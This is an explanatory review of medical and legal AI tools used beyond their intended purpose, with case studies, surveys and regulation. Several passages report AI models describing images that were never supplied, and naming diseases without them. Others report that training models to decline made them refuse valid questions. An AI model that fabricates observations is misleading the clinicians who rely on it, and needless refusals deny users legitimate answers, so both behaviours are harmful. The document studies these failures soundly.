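A model can also give a confidence level with its answer, which leaves the user to decide whether to rely on the answer. Developers can prompt the model for a numerical confidence estimate or read the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer. Those probabilities become less reliable after training on human preferences. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a graph from OpenAI in which GPT-4 is well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.

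Another approach is to ask the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. This takes several times as much computing and works only when wrong answers vary. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for one coauthor's birthday and got three different wrong dates, so this check would have caught the error. But when they asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", every answer was 2 or 3 instead of the correct 1, so at least five of the ten answers were the same wrong number. A model that has learned outdated treatment advice could repeat it just as consistently.

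Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained two small models to state better confidence when they answer questions about medical images. They showed each training question in four versions, with the real picture or a black one, and with the original wrong options or substitutes. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of right answers became the target for its stated confidence. If it was right nine times with the picture and four times without, it should state 90% and 40%. The penalty for confidence c when the share is a is

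(c − a)²

A further penalty applies if removing the picture changes the model's stated confidence and accuracy by different amounts. In this example, confidence should drop by 50 points. This aims to make the model's confidence depend on whether it has evidence, which is close to what a doctor would want.

The table gives results for MedGemma-4B on three tests. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. AUC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

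| Test | Accuracy after training | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 80.5% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.63 → 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.53 → 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.4% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.49 → 0.51 |
| Average | 50.1% | 0.416 → 0.155 | 0.55 → 0.69 |

After training, the model was much less confident overall on MedXpertQA, the hardest test, which is an improvement because a doctor would know not to rely on it. But its confidence still separated right from wrong answers no better than chance, so a doctor could not use it to decide which answers to check, and withholding the least confident answers would be no better than withholding answers at random. On OmniMedVQA, which supplied the training questions, the model's confidence became much better at separating right from wrong answers, but its calibration got slightly worse.

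### Pictures that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them to leading models of late 2025 without any image. On average, the models described visual details over 60% of the time without mentioning that there was no image. The paper calls such a description a mirage. With the extra instructions that researchers commonly use in tests, the mirage rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

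Researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing the images. It often reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, but more often it named a disease. The diseases included melanoma, for skin photographs, and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a doctor's photograph of a rash failed to upload, a model with this fault could return a diagnosis that looked no different from one based on the picture.

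Mirages also cast doubt on tests of what models can do. Without images, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six tests of visual understanding. Chance accounts for some of this. On a yes-or-no test where a model normally scores 70%, random guessing would score 50%, which is 71% of the model's usual accuracy.

Asadi and colleagues found stronger evidence by training a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading image models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have inferred many answers from the wording of the questions. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can read X-rays, even if the model was built for that task.

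Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain mirages through the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. They compare the best model that uses the image with the best one that ignores it:

loss(ignores image) − loss(uses image) = I(answer; image | question)

The right-hand side is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question nearly gives the answer away, this is close to zero, and training favors a model that uses the image only slightly over one that ignores it. Ordinary training data also contain no examples with missing or mismatched images, so the model does not learn to decline questions in those cases.

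Their remedy adds these cases to the training data by pairing each question with its own image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind. For the last three, the correct response is to decline. The team trained ten models, some several times from different random starting points. The share of blank or wrong images that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages on blank images disappeared. Most of the remaining ones involved a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray, which is also the mix-up a hospital is most likely to make.

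The method also made models decline some valid images. Across four training runs of the same model, the share declined ranged from 3.5% to 25%. Developers who used this method would have to test each trained version, because the same training method can produce different rates of refusal on questions the model could answer.

### Recognising what is out of scope

Of these experiments, the one closest to deployment mismatch gives models information that is true but does not apply to the question. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) contains 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an option for insufficient information. A question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. The model then gets a passage that either correctly states the 2016 wage or falsely presents it as the 2015 wage. Either passage could lead the model to the same wrong answer. Other questions vary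 the place, person or thing instead of the date.

Wang and colleagues tested six open models on questions that each had answered correctly without any passage. A true but inapplicable passage led them to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases, and a false one did so in 75.4%. OLMo-2-13B accounts for much of the first figure, as it was misled 72.8% of the time while the other five models averaged 20.6%. Adding a passage with the right answer cut the error rate to 0.9% with the inapplicable passage and 21.0% with the false one.

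In a separate test, the team asked the models whether a passage applied to the question. The models correctly rejected 62.4% of the inapplicable passages, although every passage stated its date, place or subject. When a model had rejected a passage, it still chose the wrong answer from that passage 20.3% of the time. This is similar to Li and Gu's finding that models override their own reasoning, except that here the models judged the passage and answered the question in separate requests.

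When the models had only the inapplicable passage, instructing them to use only applicable passages and otherwise abstain reduced wrong answers of this kind from 29.3% to 15.1%. It also reduced right answers from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models now abstained in most cases, as the instruction required. But accuracy also fell, from 98.7% to 91.3%, when the models had only the correct passage and therefore had no reason to abstain.

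In medicine, the equivalent would be a model citing a trial in adults when asked about a child. Both ages are in the text, so the model can compare them. The doctor's question about a steroid cream contains no such conflict. The description of the rash may be complete and the question clear, but the missing fact is whether anyone has tested the model's advice on choosing treatments. The 62.4% figure therefore does not measure how often models would recognise a task outside their scope.

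A developer could use the instructions to tell the model what the tool is for. The model would then have two texts to compare, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Their results suggest that the model would still miss some mismatches and might also decline some questions the tool was built to answer.

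## Cases of deployed systems used for another purpose

In hospitals and courts, doctors, managers, companies and judges decide what a system is used for, and they seldom record that its purpose has changed. But a few cases have left good evidence, including a regulator's warning, leaked company documents and a court opinion.

### Stroke software as a diagnosis

A large vessel occlusion is a blockage in one of the main arteries of the brain, and a common cause of stroke. Doctors can often remove the clot, but they have to act quickly, so several companies sell software that checks brain scans for these blockages and alerts the stroke team. The FDA cleared this software for triage, meaning it helps radiologists read the most suspicious scans first. A radiologist still reads every scan, including those without an alert.

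In April 2022 the FDA wrote to healthcare providers because information from real-world use suggested that some of them might not know the software's intended use. The letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), warns that relying on the software for diagnosis could lead to missed strokes, injury or death. It does not say how often this had happened and describes no injured patient.

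A scan without an alert can still show a blockage, because the software misses some. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, a review, cites an evaluation at several hospitals in which such software found more than 87% of blockages in the first segment of the middle cerebral artery, called M1. It found only 69% of those in M2, the branches just beyond. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients with suspected strokes, of whom 70 have a blockage in M1 and 30 have one in M2. If the software detects 87% and 69% of these and raises a false alarm on a tenth of the other scans, the results are:

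| | Blockage | No blockage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 82 | 90 | 172 |
| No alert | 18 | 810 | 828 |

When the software gives no alert, a patient's chance of having a blockage falls from 10% to about 2% (18 of 828). In triage, a radiologist reads those 18 scans later, so the error usually causes a delay. If a doctor takes the missing alert as a diagnosis, the same errors do much more harm, because the 18 patients may get no treatment.

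*Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence* (Kunst, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested two widely used products on data from two American medical centres. The FDA funded the study, and some of its researchers took part. The American College of Radiology (2023), whose members also took part, reports that both products did about as well as their makers had stated on the internal carotid artery and M1. They did worse on M2 and the other smaller branches, and in quite a few cases they could not interpret the scan. A doctor who applied the makers' figures to the whole brain would therefore have been too confident.

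The College also explains how doctors can end up using triage software for diagnosis without anyone deciding to misuse it. The makers' phone apps send results almost immediately to the doctors who choose the treatment, with little or no warning that the results are for triage only. A doctor may then act before a radiologist has checked the scan, especially when no expert radiologist is available. The College represents radiologists, who have an interest in doctors consulting them, but the FDA had raised the same concern a year earlier.

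The software probably saves time when it is used for triage. Diagnostic Imaging describes a study in which it cut the time from a patient's arrival to the start of clot removal by 11.2 minutes. The researchers thought that having the whole team on one communication platform might account for much of this. If so, switching off the phone messages that make misuse easy would also lose much of the time saved. Few studies have shown that the software improves patients' recovery.

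### The Epic Deterioration Index and COVID-19

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built its Deterioration Index using data from more than 130,000 hospital stays at three healthcare organisations between 2012 and 2016. The index scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, based on vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. A higher score means a greater risk that the patient will soon die or need an emergency team or intensive care.

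In spring 2020 hospitals began using the index for COVID-19, a disease that did not exist when Epic collected the data. KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020) summarises a report that dozens of hospitals were using it this way while many were still struggling to validate it for the new disease. Epic encouraged this use. In May, Epic (2020) announced that 21 organisations were using the index for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients, and that the scores helped clinicians decide whom to monitor closely and whom to transfer to a hospital with free intensive care beds. It had also released an update to help hospitals measure how well the index worked on these patients. As evidence, Epic cited a health system where the index had shown a high risk more than three hours ahead in over 40% of the cases in which a patient needed a ventilator, which leaves up to 60% of such cases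 without the same warning.

*Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*, by Singh, Valley and colleagues, was the first published independent evaluation of the index on any patients. It covered 392 COVID-19 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. In 103 of these, the patient needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The index had an AUC of 0.79. Patients reached a high-risk threshold of 68.8 in 14% of the stays, and 74% of those patients deteriorated. But only 39% of the patients who deteriorated had reached the threshold.

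Most of this is input shift, since the hospitals were still using the index to predict which patients would get worse. Singh and colleagues also tested it for a different use, choosing patients who could safely move to less intensive care, such as a field hospital. For patients still in hospital after 48 hours, the AUC for later deterioration was only 0.65. About 10% of those who stayed below a low-risk threshold later deteriorated. Singh and colleagues advise against reducing a patient's care based on the index alone.

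COVID-19 does not seem to explain the index's weaknesses. At the same hospital, Cummings, Ansari and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, compared the index with their own model. The index had an AUC of 0.80 for patients with COVID-19 and 0.76 for others. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled seven studies and found an average AUC of 0.79. The index's AUC in the three COVID-19 groups was 0.80, 0.79 and 0.63, so it did badly in one of them. But Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, found that it also ranked patients poorly over a whole stay in a general group of 13,737. A stronger criticism of the hospitals is that they relied on a score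 that had no peer-reviewed evidence behind it, even for the patients Epic had designed it for.

An unchanged AUC also does not mean a threshold will work equally well for both groups. In Cummings and colleagues' data, 24% of COVID-19 patients deteriorated, compared with 4% of the others. Singh and colleagues' figures imply that the high-risk threshold raised a false alarm for about 5% of the patients who did not deteriorate. If that rate and the 39% detection rate also held for 1,000 patients without COVID-19, the threshold would flag about 16 of the 40 who deteriorate and 46 of the 960 who don't. Only a quarter of the flagged patients would deteriorate, compared with three quarters in the COVID-19 group. A hospital that used one threshold for everyone would have to interpret the same score differently depending on the disease.

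Nobody knows whether the index helped or harmed patients with COVID-19. Clinicians in Michigan could not see the scores during the study, so the predictions could not be self-fulfilling, but the study also could not test whether seeing the scores improved care. Yet Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals tap Epic AI tool to identify COVID-19 patients* lists the university among the hospitals using the index. A count of hospitals using a tool may therefore include some where it influenced no decisions.

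### Watson for Oncology

IBM built Watson for Oncology to recommend cancer treatments, and hospitals used it for that purpose. But specialists at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, trained it, and IBM sold it around the world, so the judgement it reproduced was not always suited to the patients it advised on.

Most of the evidence comes from two internal IBM presentations from mid-2017, which STAT described in part in *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). For each type of cancer, one or two doctors trained the system on invented patients, from 106 cases for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. IBM chose these numbers without advice from statisticians. The system thus learned what a few specialists would prescribe, which sometimes departed from the national guidelines that many American oncologists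 follow. Doctors in other countries complained that the advice often did not suit their patients.

One example in the presentations was a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug whose label warns that it can cause severe or fatal bleeding and should not be given to patients who are bleeding seriously. According to Advisory Board (2018), the hospital said it believed such recommendations came from IBM's testing of the system and that no actual patient had received them. IBM said it had released 11 updates in the past year and added national guidelines for several cancers.

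The hospital also defended the invented cases, arguing that old records may not reflect the newest treatment standards, which change quickly, and show only how its own doctors had treated people. This is reasonable, and real records would also have had confounding. But invented patients have no outcomes, so if a specialist wrongly preferred one drug to another, nothing in the training cases could have corrected the mistake.

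IBM's published studies also did not show whether patients did better with Watson's advice, because they measured how often it agreed with oncologists. According to one of the presentations, IBM had designed these studies to make unfavourable results unlikely. The IBM executive who wrote the presentations warned that a rigorous study could embarrass the company now that the product was on sale.

The presentations mention no patient harmed by the advice. Fortune (2018) reported this as "no patients were harmed", which is a stronger claim than the evidence allows. IBM reported that 230 hospitals used its cancer and genomics products, but the documents do not show how many doctors followed bad advice or how many overruled it. One doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM that they could not use the product for most cases, so poor advice may often have had no effect.

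### New uses that hospital staff found

Using a system for another purpose can also help patients. In *Beyond prediction*, Keim-Malpass, Moorman and colleagues describe new uses that staff at the University of Virginia's hospitals found for CoMET, a monitoring system in use there since 2015. Its developers trained CoMET to give early warning of events such as sepsis or the emergency insertion of a breathing tube. It combines signals from bedside monitors with laboratory results, vital signs and age, and shows how far a patient's risk of these events has risen above normal. Keim-Malpass and colleagues call the new uses "off-target" and compare them to prescribing a drug for a condition that the drug's maker has not formally studied.

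The first case is a 44-year-old man who had received organ transplants and was being treated for an infection. After he left intensive care, his risk scores rose to nearly four times the normal level. Because of this, the staff checked which antibiotics worked against the bacteria and found that they were resistant to the one he was taking. The staff changed the drug, and his scores fell.

In the second case, a 73-year-old man needed a breathing tube after a heart procedure went wrong, and his risk score rose to nearly six. Staff treated him for excess fluid and gave him antibiotics after an X-ray showed pneumonia. He improved, the score fell below two, and he went home two days later. Keim-Malpass and colleagues present the drop in his score as a sign that the treatment was working and that he was ready to leave.

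In the third case, staff can see the scores of every patient on a ward on one screen. A doctor might use the screen to decide where to begin the morning round, and a senior nurse might use it to assign staff.

The paper by Keim-Malpass and colleagues is good evidence that staff invent new uses for CoMET, but weak evidence that those uses work, because it relies on two patients, a description of the ward screen and feedback from staff. It has no comparison group and no count of how often a score fell while the patient was getting worse or rose for no useful reason. Two of the five people who wrote it work for the company that makes CoMET. Keim-Malpass and colleagues want hospitals to collect long-term data on how staff use the scores and what happens to patients.

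Some of these uses are easier to defend than others. Ranking the patients on a ward is close to CoMET's original task, since the doctor wants to start with the patient most likely to deteriorate. The case of the man with the resistant infection is also reassuring, because the score only prompted a laboratory test, and the test justified the new antibiotic. A false alarm would probably have led to one unnecessary test.

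Using a low score to discharge a patient is riskier. CoMET learned from people under hospital care, so a low score may partly reflect oxygen, drugs and nurses that the patient will not have at home. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk failed for this reason. In the second case, the staff could see that the man was better, and an X-ray had shown them what to treat, so the score may have added little.

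Judging a treatment by the score has a similar problem. A patient's score may fall because the drug worked, because an earlier drug took effect or because the patient was recovering anyway. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare patients whose treatment changed with similar patients whose treatment did not.

### COMPAS in a Wisconsin court

COMPAS rates offenders from one to ten on three risks, based mostly on criminal history: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) explains that the company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments decide where to place offenders, how to manage them and what treatment they need. Wisconsin's corrections department adopted it statewide in 2012. By then, American courts had also begun to use such tools in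 sentencing, encouraged by judges' and lawyers' organisations that wanted to reduce reoffending.

Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The report that officials prepared for his sentencing showed high scores on all three risks. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant for deciding how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison. The prosecutor still cited them as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and gave him six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

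The question changes here much as it did when the doctor moved from a diagnosis to a cream. The Wisconsin Supreme Court called the scores a "poor fit" for deciding how long or severe a sentence should be. A sentence is also supposed to punish past conduct and deter other people, and an offender's chance of committing another crime has no bearing on how much punishment the last crime deserves.

The score is an incomplete guide even to public safety. It estimates how often people with similar records reoffend, but a judge choosing between prison and probation needs to know how each would change that risk. The court cited the American Bar Association's concern that placing low-risk offenders among higher-risk ones may make the low-risk group more likely to reoffend. Wisconsin offenders may also have differed from the people COMPAS was developed on, and nobody had yet completed a statistical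 check of the tool in Wisconsin.

The court nevertheless upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may not use the scores to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but may consider them as one factor among others when deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. In practice these decisions are hard to separate, because a judge who concludes that supervision would be unsafe will usually choose prison.

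The record does not show whether the scores harmed Loomis. The judge later said the sentence would have been the same without them. That may be true, but Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with clinicians suggests that people are not always good at telling what influenced them.

The ruling also changed how equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, describes the product. Its page *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* presents the decision as affirming the use of COMPAS in sentencing, though it quotes the condition that judges observe the court's limits. The presentence report had warned against that use. Freeman, writing in a law journal, criticised the court for offering only a series of "warning labels".

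### How common such use is

None of these cases shows how often people use a system for another purpose. Measuring this would require the total number of uses and the reason for each one. The FDA's letter provides neither, so the practice could be limited to a few careless hospitals or be widespread.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. The public learned about Watson's problems because someone leaked documents, and about Loomis because he appealed. A defendant who got probation partly because of a low score had no reason to complain, even if the judge had misused the score in the same way. Reports of success are selective too, since staff are more likely to remember and publish the case in which a rising score led them to a resistant infection than one in which they found nothing.

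Even serious harm can be hard to trace to the software. If a doctor sees no alert and sends a stroke patient home, the hospital's records may show only a missed stroke. Unless someone noted that the doctor had relied on the software, an investigator would have no reason to suspect it. The FDA encourages doctors to report suspected problems, but they won't report the software unless they suspect it was involved. There is also little record of doctors overruling the software's advice, so these cases cannot show how often doctors' judgement prevented harm.

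All five systems were in use before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Hospitals and courts had to install or adopt them, which left contracts, protocols and transcripts that others could examine. A doctor can put a chatbot to a new use by typing a different question, often without anyone else seeing it, so case reports will probably miss most such uses. To estimate how common they are, researchers have to survey a defined group of users or examine a sample of their conversations.

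## Surveys of use outside the stated purpose, and the labels and rules meant to prevent it

Surveys can find some uses that case reports miss. Whether such a use is outside the tool's purpose depends on what the maker has stated, and makers often state very little. The rules on stated purposes mostly apply to makers and leave doctors a good deal of freedom.

### Swedish doctors and "shadow AI"

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools that an employer or regulator has not approved. Petersson, Irgang and colleagues studied it in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (2026), using written answers from 357 physicians. A polling company invited 557 eligible physicians from its online panel in December 2023 and January 2024, and paid about $148 for each completed questionnaire. The survey excluded physicians who did not use AI at work, so it cannot measure what share of Swedish physicians do.

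The questionnaire asked physicians how AI had changed their work, what tasks it could make easier, why they used it or not, and what made it hard to introduce. It did not ask about unauthorised tools, and the researchers had not expected so many answers to describe tools that nobody had certified or bought for medical use, mainly ChatGPT on personal accounts and devices. They restarted their analysis to study these answers.

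Physicians used the tools to get second opinions on difficult diagnoses, look up rare diseases, keep up with research and turn radiology reports into letters that patients could understand. One physician entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results, without identifying details, and got a list of possible diagnoses. Several had programmed their own tools.

Most of the clinical uses that Petersson and colleagues quote concern diagnosis. Treatment comes up mainly in one physician's wish for help with drug choices that depend on many variables. This is weak evidence that doctors avoided asking chatbots about treatment, because the answers were short and the paper quotes only some of them.

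The study gives no figure for how common any of these uses was. Physicians may have left out uses that broke their employer's rules, especially as nobody asked about them. Those keen on technology were probably more likely to respond. The answers rarely explained how physicians checked the chatbot's output, and they were two and a half years old when the study appeared in July 2026.

Petersson and colleagues call clinical use of ChatGPT a regulatory violation, because EU law requires an assessment of any software intended for diagnosis or treatment. That claim seems too strong when applied to an individual doctor, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a product's purpose by what its manufacturer states. A chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose may therefore not count as a medical device. A hospital can still forbid its use. Petersson and colleagues doubt that bans alone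 would work, and suggest that hospitals let doctors try such tools under supervision.

### Should doctors keep to the designed purpose?

Smith and Ives (2025), in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, asked people in the UK what rules health professionals should follow when using AI. Their pilot survey had 42 respondents, recruited through social media and existing networks. Only 13 were health professionals, and 19 were patients.

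One proposed rule was that professionals should use an AI only for the purpose it was designed for. Twenty-eight respondents called this essential, eight called it important, and one called it unimportant.

The written comments were more divided. Some respondents thought the rule might stifle innovation, and one pointed out that doctors already prescribe diabetes drugs for weight loss. Another suggested allowing new uses if they had ethical approval. Others wanted professionals to keep to the designed use because it was most likely to have been tested. The disagreement seems to be about exceptions to a rule that most respondents supported. The published ratings do not separate professionals from patients, so they cannot show whether professionals disagreed.

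Slightly more respondents supported another rule, with thirty-eight thinking it essential or important that professionals use AI only when working within their own competence. The doctor in the opening example, who turned to the classifier because the rash was hard to identify, might break that rule as well.

### What makers state about their products

Doctors can keep to a tool's purpose only if they can find out what it is. In *How AI should be used in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024) checked the intended-use statements of 139 AI products sold in Europe for six items that international standards recommend.

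| Item | Statements that included it |
|---|---|
| How the product works or how to use its output | 116 (83%) |
| Part of the body | 115 (83%) |
| Medical condition | 89 (64%) |
| Who should use it | 81 (58%) |
| Which patients it is for | 29 (21%) |
| Where it should be used | 24 (17%) |

Only seven of the 139 statements (5%) included all six items, and more than half included three or fewer. One described its product only as software for "prioritization of radiographs and emphasis of abnormalities". A radiologist could not tell from that statement whether the product was intended for use on children.

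The scoring was also fairly generous. For example, one product measures calcium in the heart's arteries and reports a level of risk. Its statement got credit for explaining how the product works, though it named no condition, user or type of patient. It described the output but not the decision the output was meant to support.

Thirteen statements contained disclaimers that contradicted their own claims. For example, one chest X-ray tool lists suspected findings, but its maker says it is not for diagnosis or for planning care, so doctors have to guess what the list is for.

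Newer European rules had not clearly solved the problem. Ten of the 32 products certified under the current regulation named the intended patients, compared with 19 of the 107 certified under the old one. But only 17 of the 32 named a medical condition, compared with 72 of the 107. The makers supplied these statements in 2022, and the makers of another 46 products did not respond. The products' certification documents may contain more detail.

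No regulator checks the purpose of open-source models, which anyone can download and build into a product. Their developers often describe them in a document called a model card. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, analysed 265 such documents from GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models. About 27% listed out-of-scope uses. The researchers had selected documents that discussed ethical issues, so the share among all model documents is probably lower.

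Some of these warnings are useful. The developer of a model that predicts personality from text says that nobody should use it for critical decisions about people in employment, education or legal matters, which clearly rules out these new uses whether or not the prediction is correct. Other warnings are too general to help, such as one against using a model in a product without "adequate assessment of risks and mitigation".

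### The Model Facts label

*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a one-page label for doctors called "Model Facts". The idea came when someone asked whether a hospital could use a model to decide who should go to intensive care. The model estimates, at admission, a patient's risk of dying during the hospital stay. It had performed well on past patients, at other hospitals and in live use. Its team had already agreed to use it to start early conversations about the goals of care, and to involve palliative care specialists when the risk was high.

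A hospital that allocated beds by the mortality model's scores could repeat the mistake of the pneumonia model, which rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them intensively. Even the team did not see this danger at first, because the patients, the data and the prediction would all stay the same. They recognized it when they remembered the pneumonia model.

The label resembles the information sheet for a drug. It summarises what the model predicts, how well it performed and on whom, how to use it and when not to. The paper's example, for a model that predicts sepsis, warns doctors not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. It also warns against assigning treatment automatically. Each hospital would need its own version with local results, updated as the model changed.

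Sendak and colleagues present the label as a draft that needs rigorous testing, and they give no evidence that it changes what doctors do. They cite randomised trials of "drug facts boxes", which summarise a drug's benefits and harms, as a precedent. Those trials make the idea more plausible but did not test whether a label stops people from using a prediction for a new decision.

Evidence from other written warnings is not encouraging. The warning in Eric Loomis's presentence report did not stop the judge from citing his COMPAS scores. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment missed more treatments after an abstention, even though they had confirmed that they understood it. Neither case used a Model Facts label, and warnings that people obey are less likely to attract attention.

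Where the label appears probably matters too. Sendak and colleagues leave open whether the label should be in the patient's record, in the software or in an online registry, and ask what to do when a prediction arrives as a text message. A label in a registry would be of little use to a doctor who gets a stroke alert by phone and has minutes to act.

In MIT News' *3 Questions*, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi argues that labels for general-purpose models should list approved and unapproved uses and the time and place the training data came from. Her example is a model that a developer has tested for turning clinical notes into billing codes. A hospital could ask the same model which patients should see a specialist, but the billing tests would not support that use. Ghassemi also thinks that having to disclose a model's limits would make developers more careful, even if doctors don't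 read the label.

### American rules

The FDA decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States and for what purposes, but it does not control how doctors use them. *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), an article in a Vanderbilt University law journal, explains that doctors may use an authorised device off-label, meaning outside its stated intended use, if they are practising medicine and do not alter the device. They are expected to know its risks and to have sound scientific reasons and evidence for the new use. A patient who is harmed may sue for malpractice.

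Companies have less freedom, because the FDA can treat promotion of an off-label use as evidence that a company has misbranded its product. Companies may also have to warn about dangerous uses. In one case, a surgeon used a surgical robot to remove an obese patient's prostate, although the manual advised against this, and the patient had serious complications. Washington State's highest court ruled that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon.

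Some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device at all, because Congress exempted it in 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by a law firm, sets out the four conditions for the exemption:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
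4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The skin classifier fails the first condition because it analyses photographs. A program that reads the typed diagnosis "eczema", looks up a guideline and suggests a steroid cream could meet all four. The FDA might therefore review the tool that names the disease but not the one that recommends the treatment. This makes some sense if doctors can check the guideline, since they have no equivalent way to check a neural network's reading of a photograph. But the exemption depends on doctors checking, and the experiments on false reliance suggest that they often follow wrong advice.

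The FDA loosened its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will no longer enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The requirement that only one be appropriate matters for treatment, where doctors often have several reasonable options. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued the revision without public comment, and that the revision does not mention AI specifically, although the agency's head presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

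The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is non-binding. It dates from 29 January and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. The FDA points out that software intended for patients or their carers can count as a medical device even if a similar tool for doctors would be exempt.

These rules depend on how the maker intends the product to be used. The FDA can infer this intent from advertising, training material and other evidence, including how people use the product. But a system based on stated purposes is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that its maker does not promote for medicine.

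The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 begins to address products built on general-purpose AI models. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the discussion paper contains 26 questions and sets no policy. One proposal would let a developer file technical information about a model, which companies could then use when they seek approval for their own devices. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that this filing would not authorise the model for any intended use. Each company would still have to show that its device was safe and effective.

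Few if any generative AI products have done this. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of which don't use generative AI. A later MedTech Dive article makes the stronger claim that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law covering AI in many fields, also starts from the purpose that the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, consider misuse they can reasonably foresee, document the system and show that it meets the Act's requirements. Organisations that use the systems must follow the provider's instructions.

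The Act also treats an organisation as the provider of an AI system, with all the provider's duties, if the organisation gives the system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. This applies to general-purpose systems too. A hospital that set up a chatbot to choose patients' treatments could become responsible for showing that the chatbot was fit for that task. It is less clear whether a doctor who types in one question about a steroid cream has changed the system's purpose in this sense.

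None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The original Act included medical devices in this group. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation remains the main European law on the purpose of medical AI.

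### Arguments for and against off-label use

Off-label use is common in medicine, and professional associations often support it. The Vanderbilt article cites paediatricians who call it appropriate in their field, where makers have tested few devices on children. Banning all off-label use of AI would probably have stopped some useful experiments, such as the Virginia hospitals' use of rising CoMET scores to prompt a check on an antibiotic.

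The Vanderbilt article argues that AI needs stricter rules than other devices. Doctors know a lot about drugs but are rarely experts in machine learning, and they often cannot see how a model reached its answer. The article recommends replacing non-binding guidance with binding federal rules, supported by state regulation.

Another difference between drugs and diagnostic models seems more important when the task changes. A drug acts on the body in much the same way whatever a doctor prescribes it for, so knowing how it works can give some support to a new use. Knowing how a diagnostic model works gives no such support if its output contains no information about the new question.

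In principle, the duty to have evidence for an off-label use already covers this case, so a blanket ban would add little. A doctor who prescribes the steroid cream would need evidence about the cream as well as the classifier's label. The harder problem is that doctors may not realise they are using a tool off-label, particularly when its statement of intended use leaves out the intended patients or the decision it supports.

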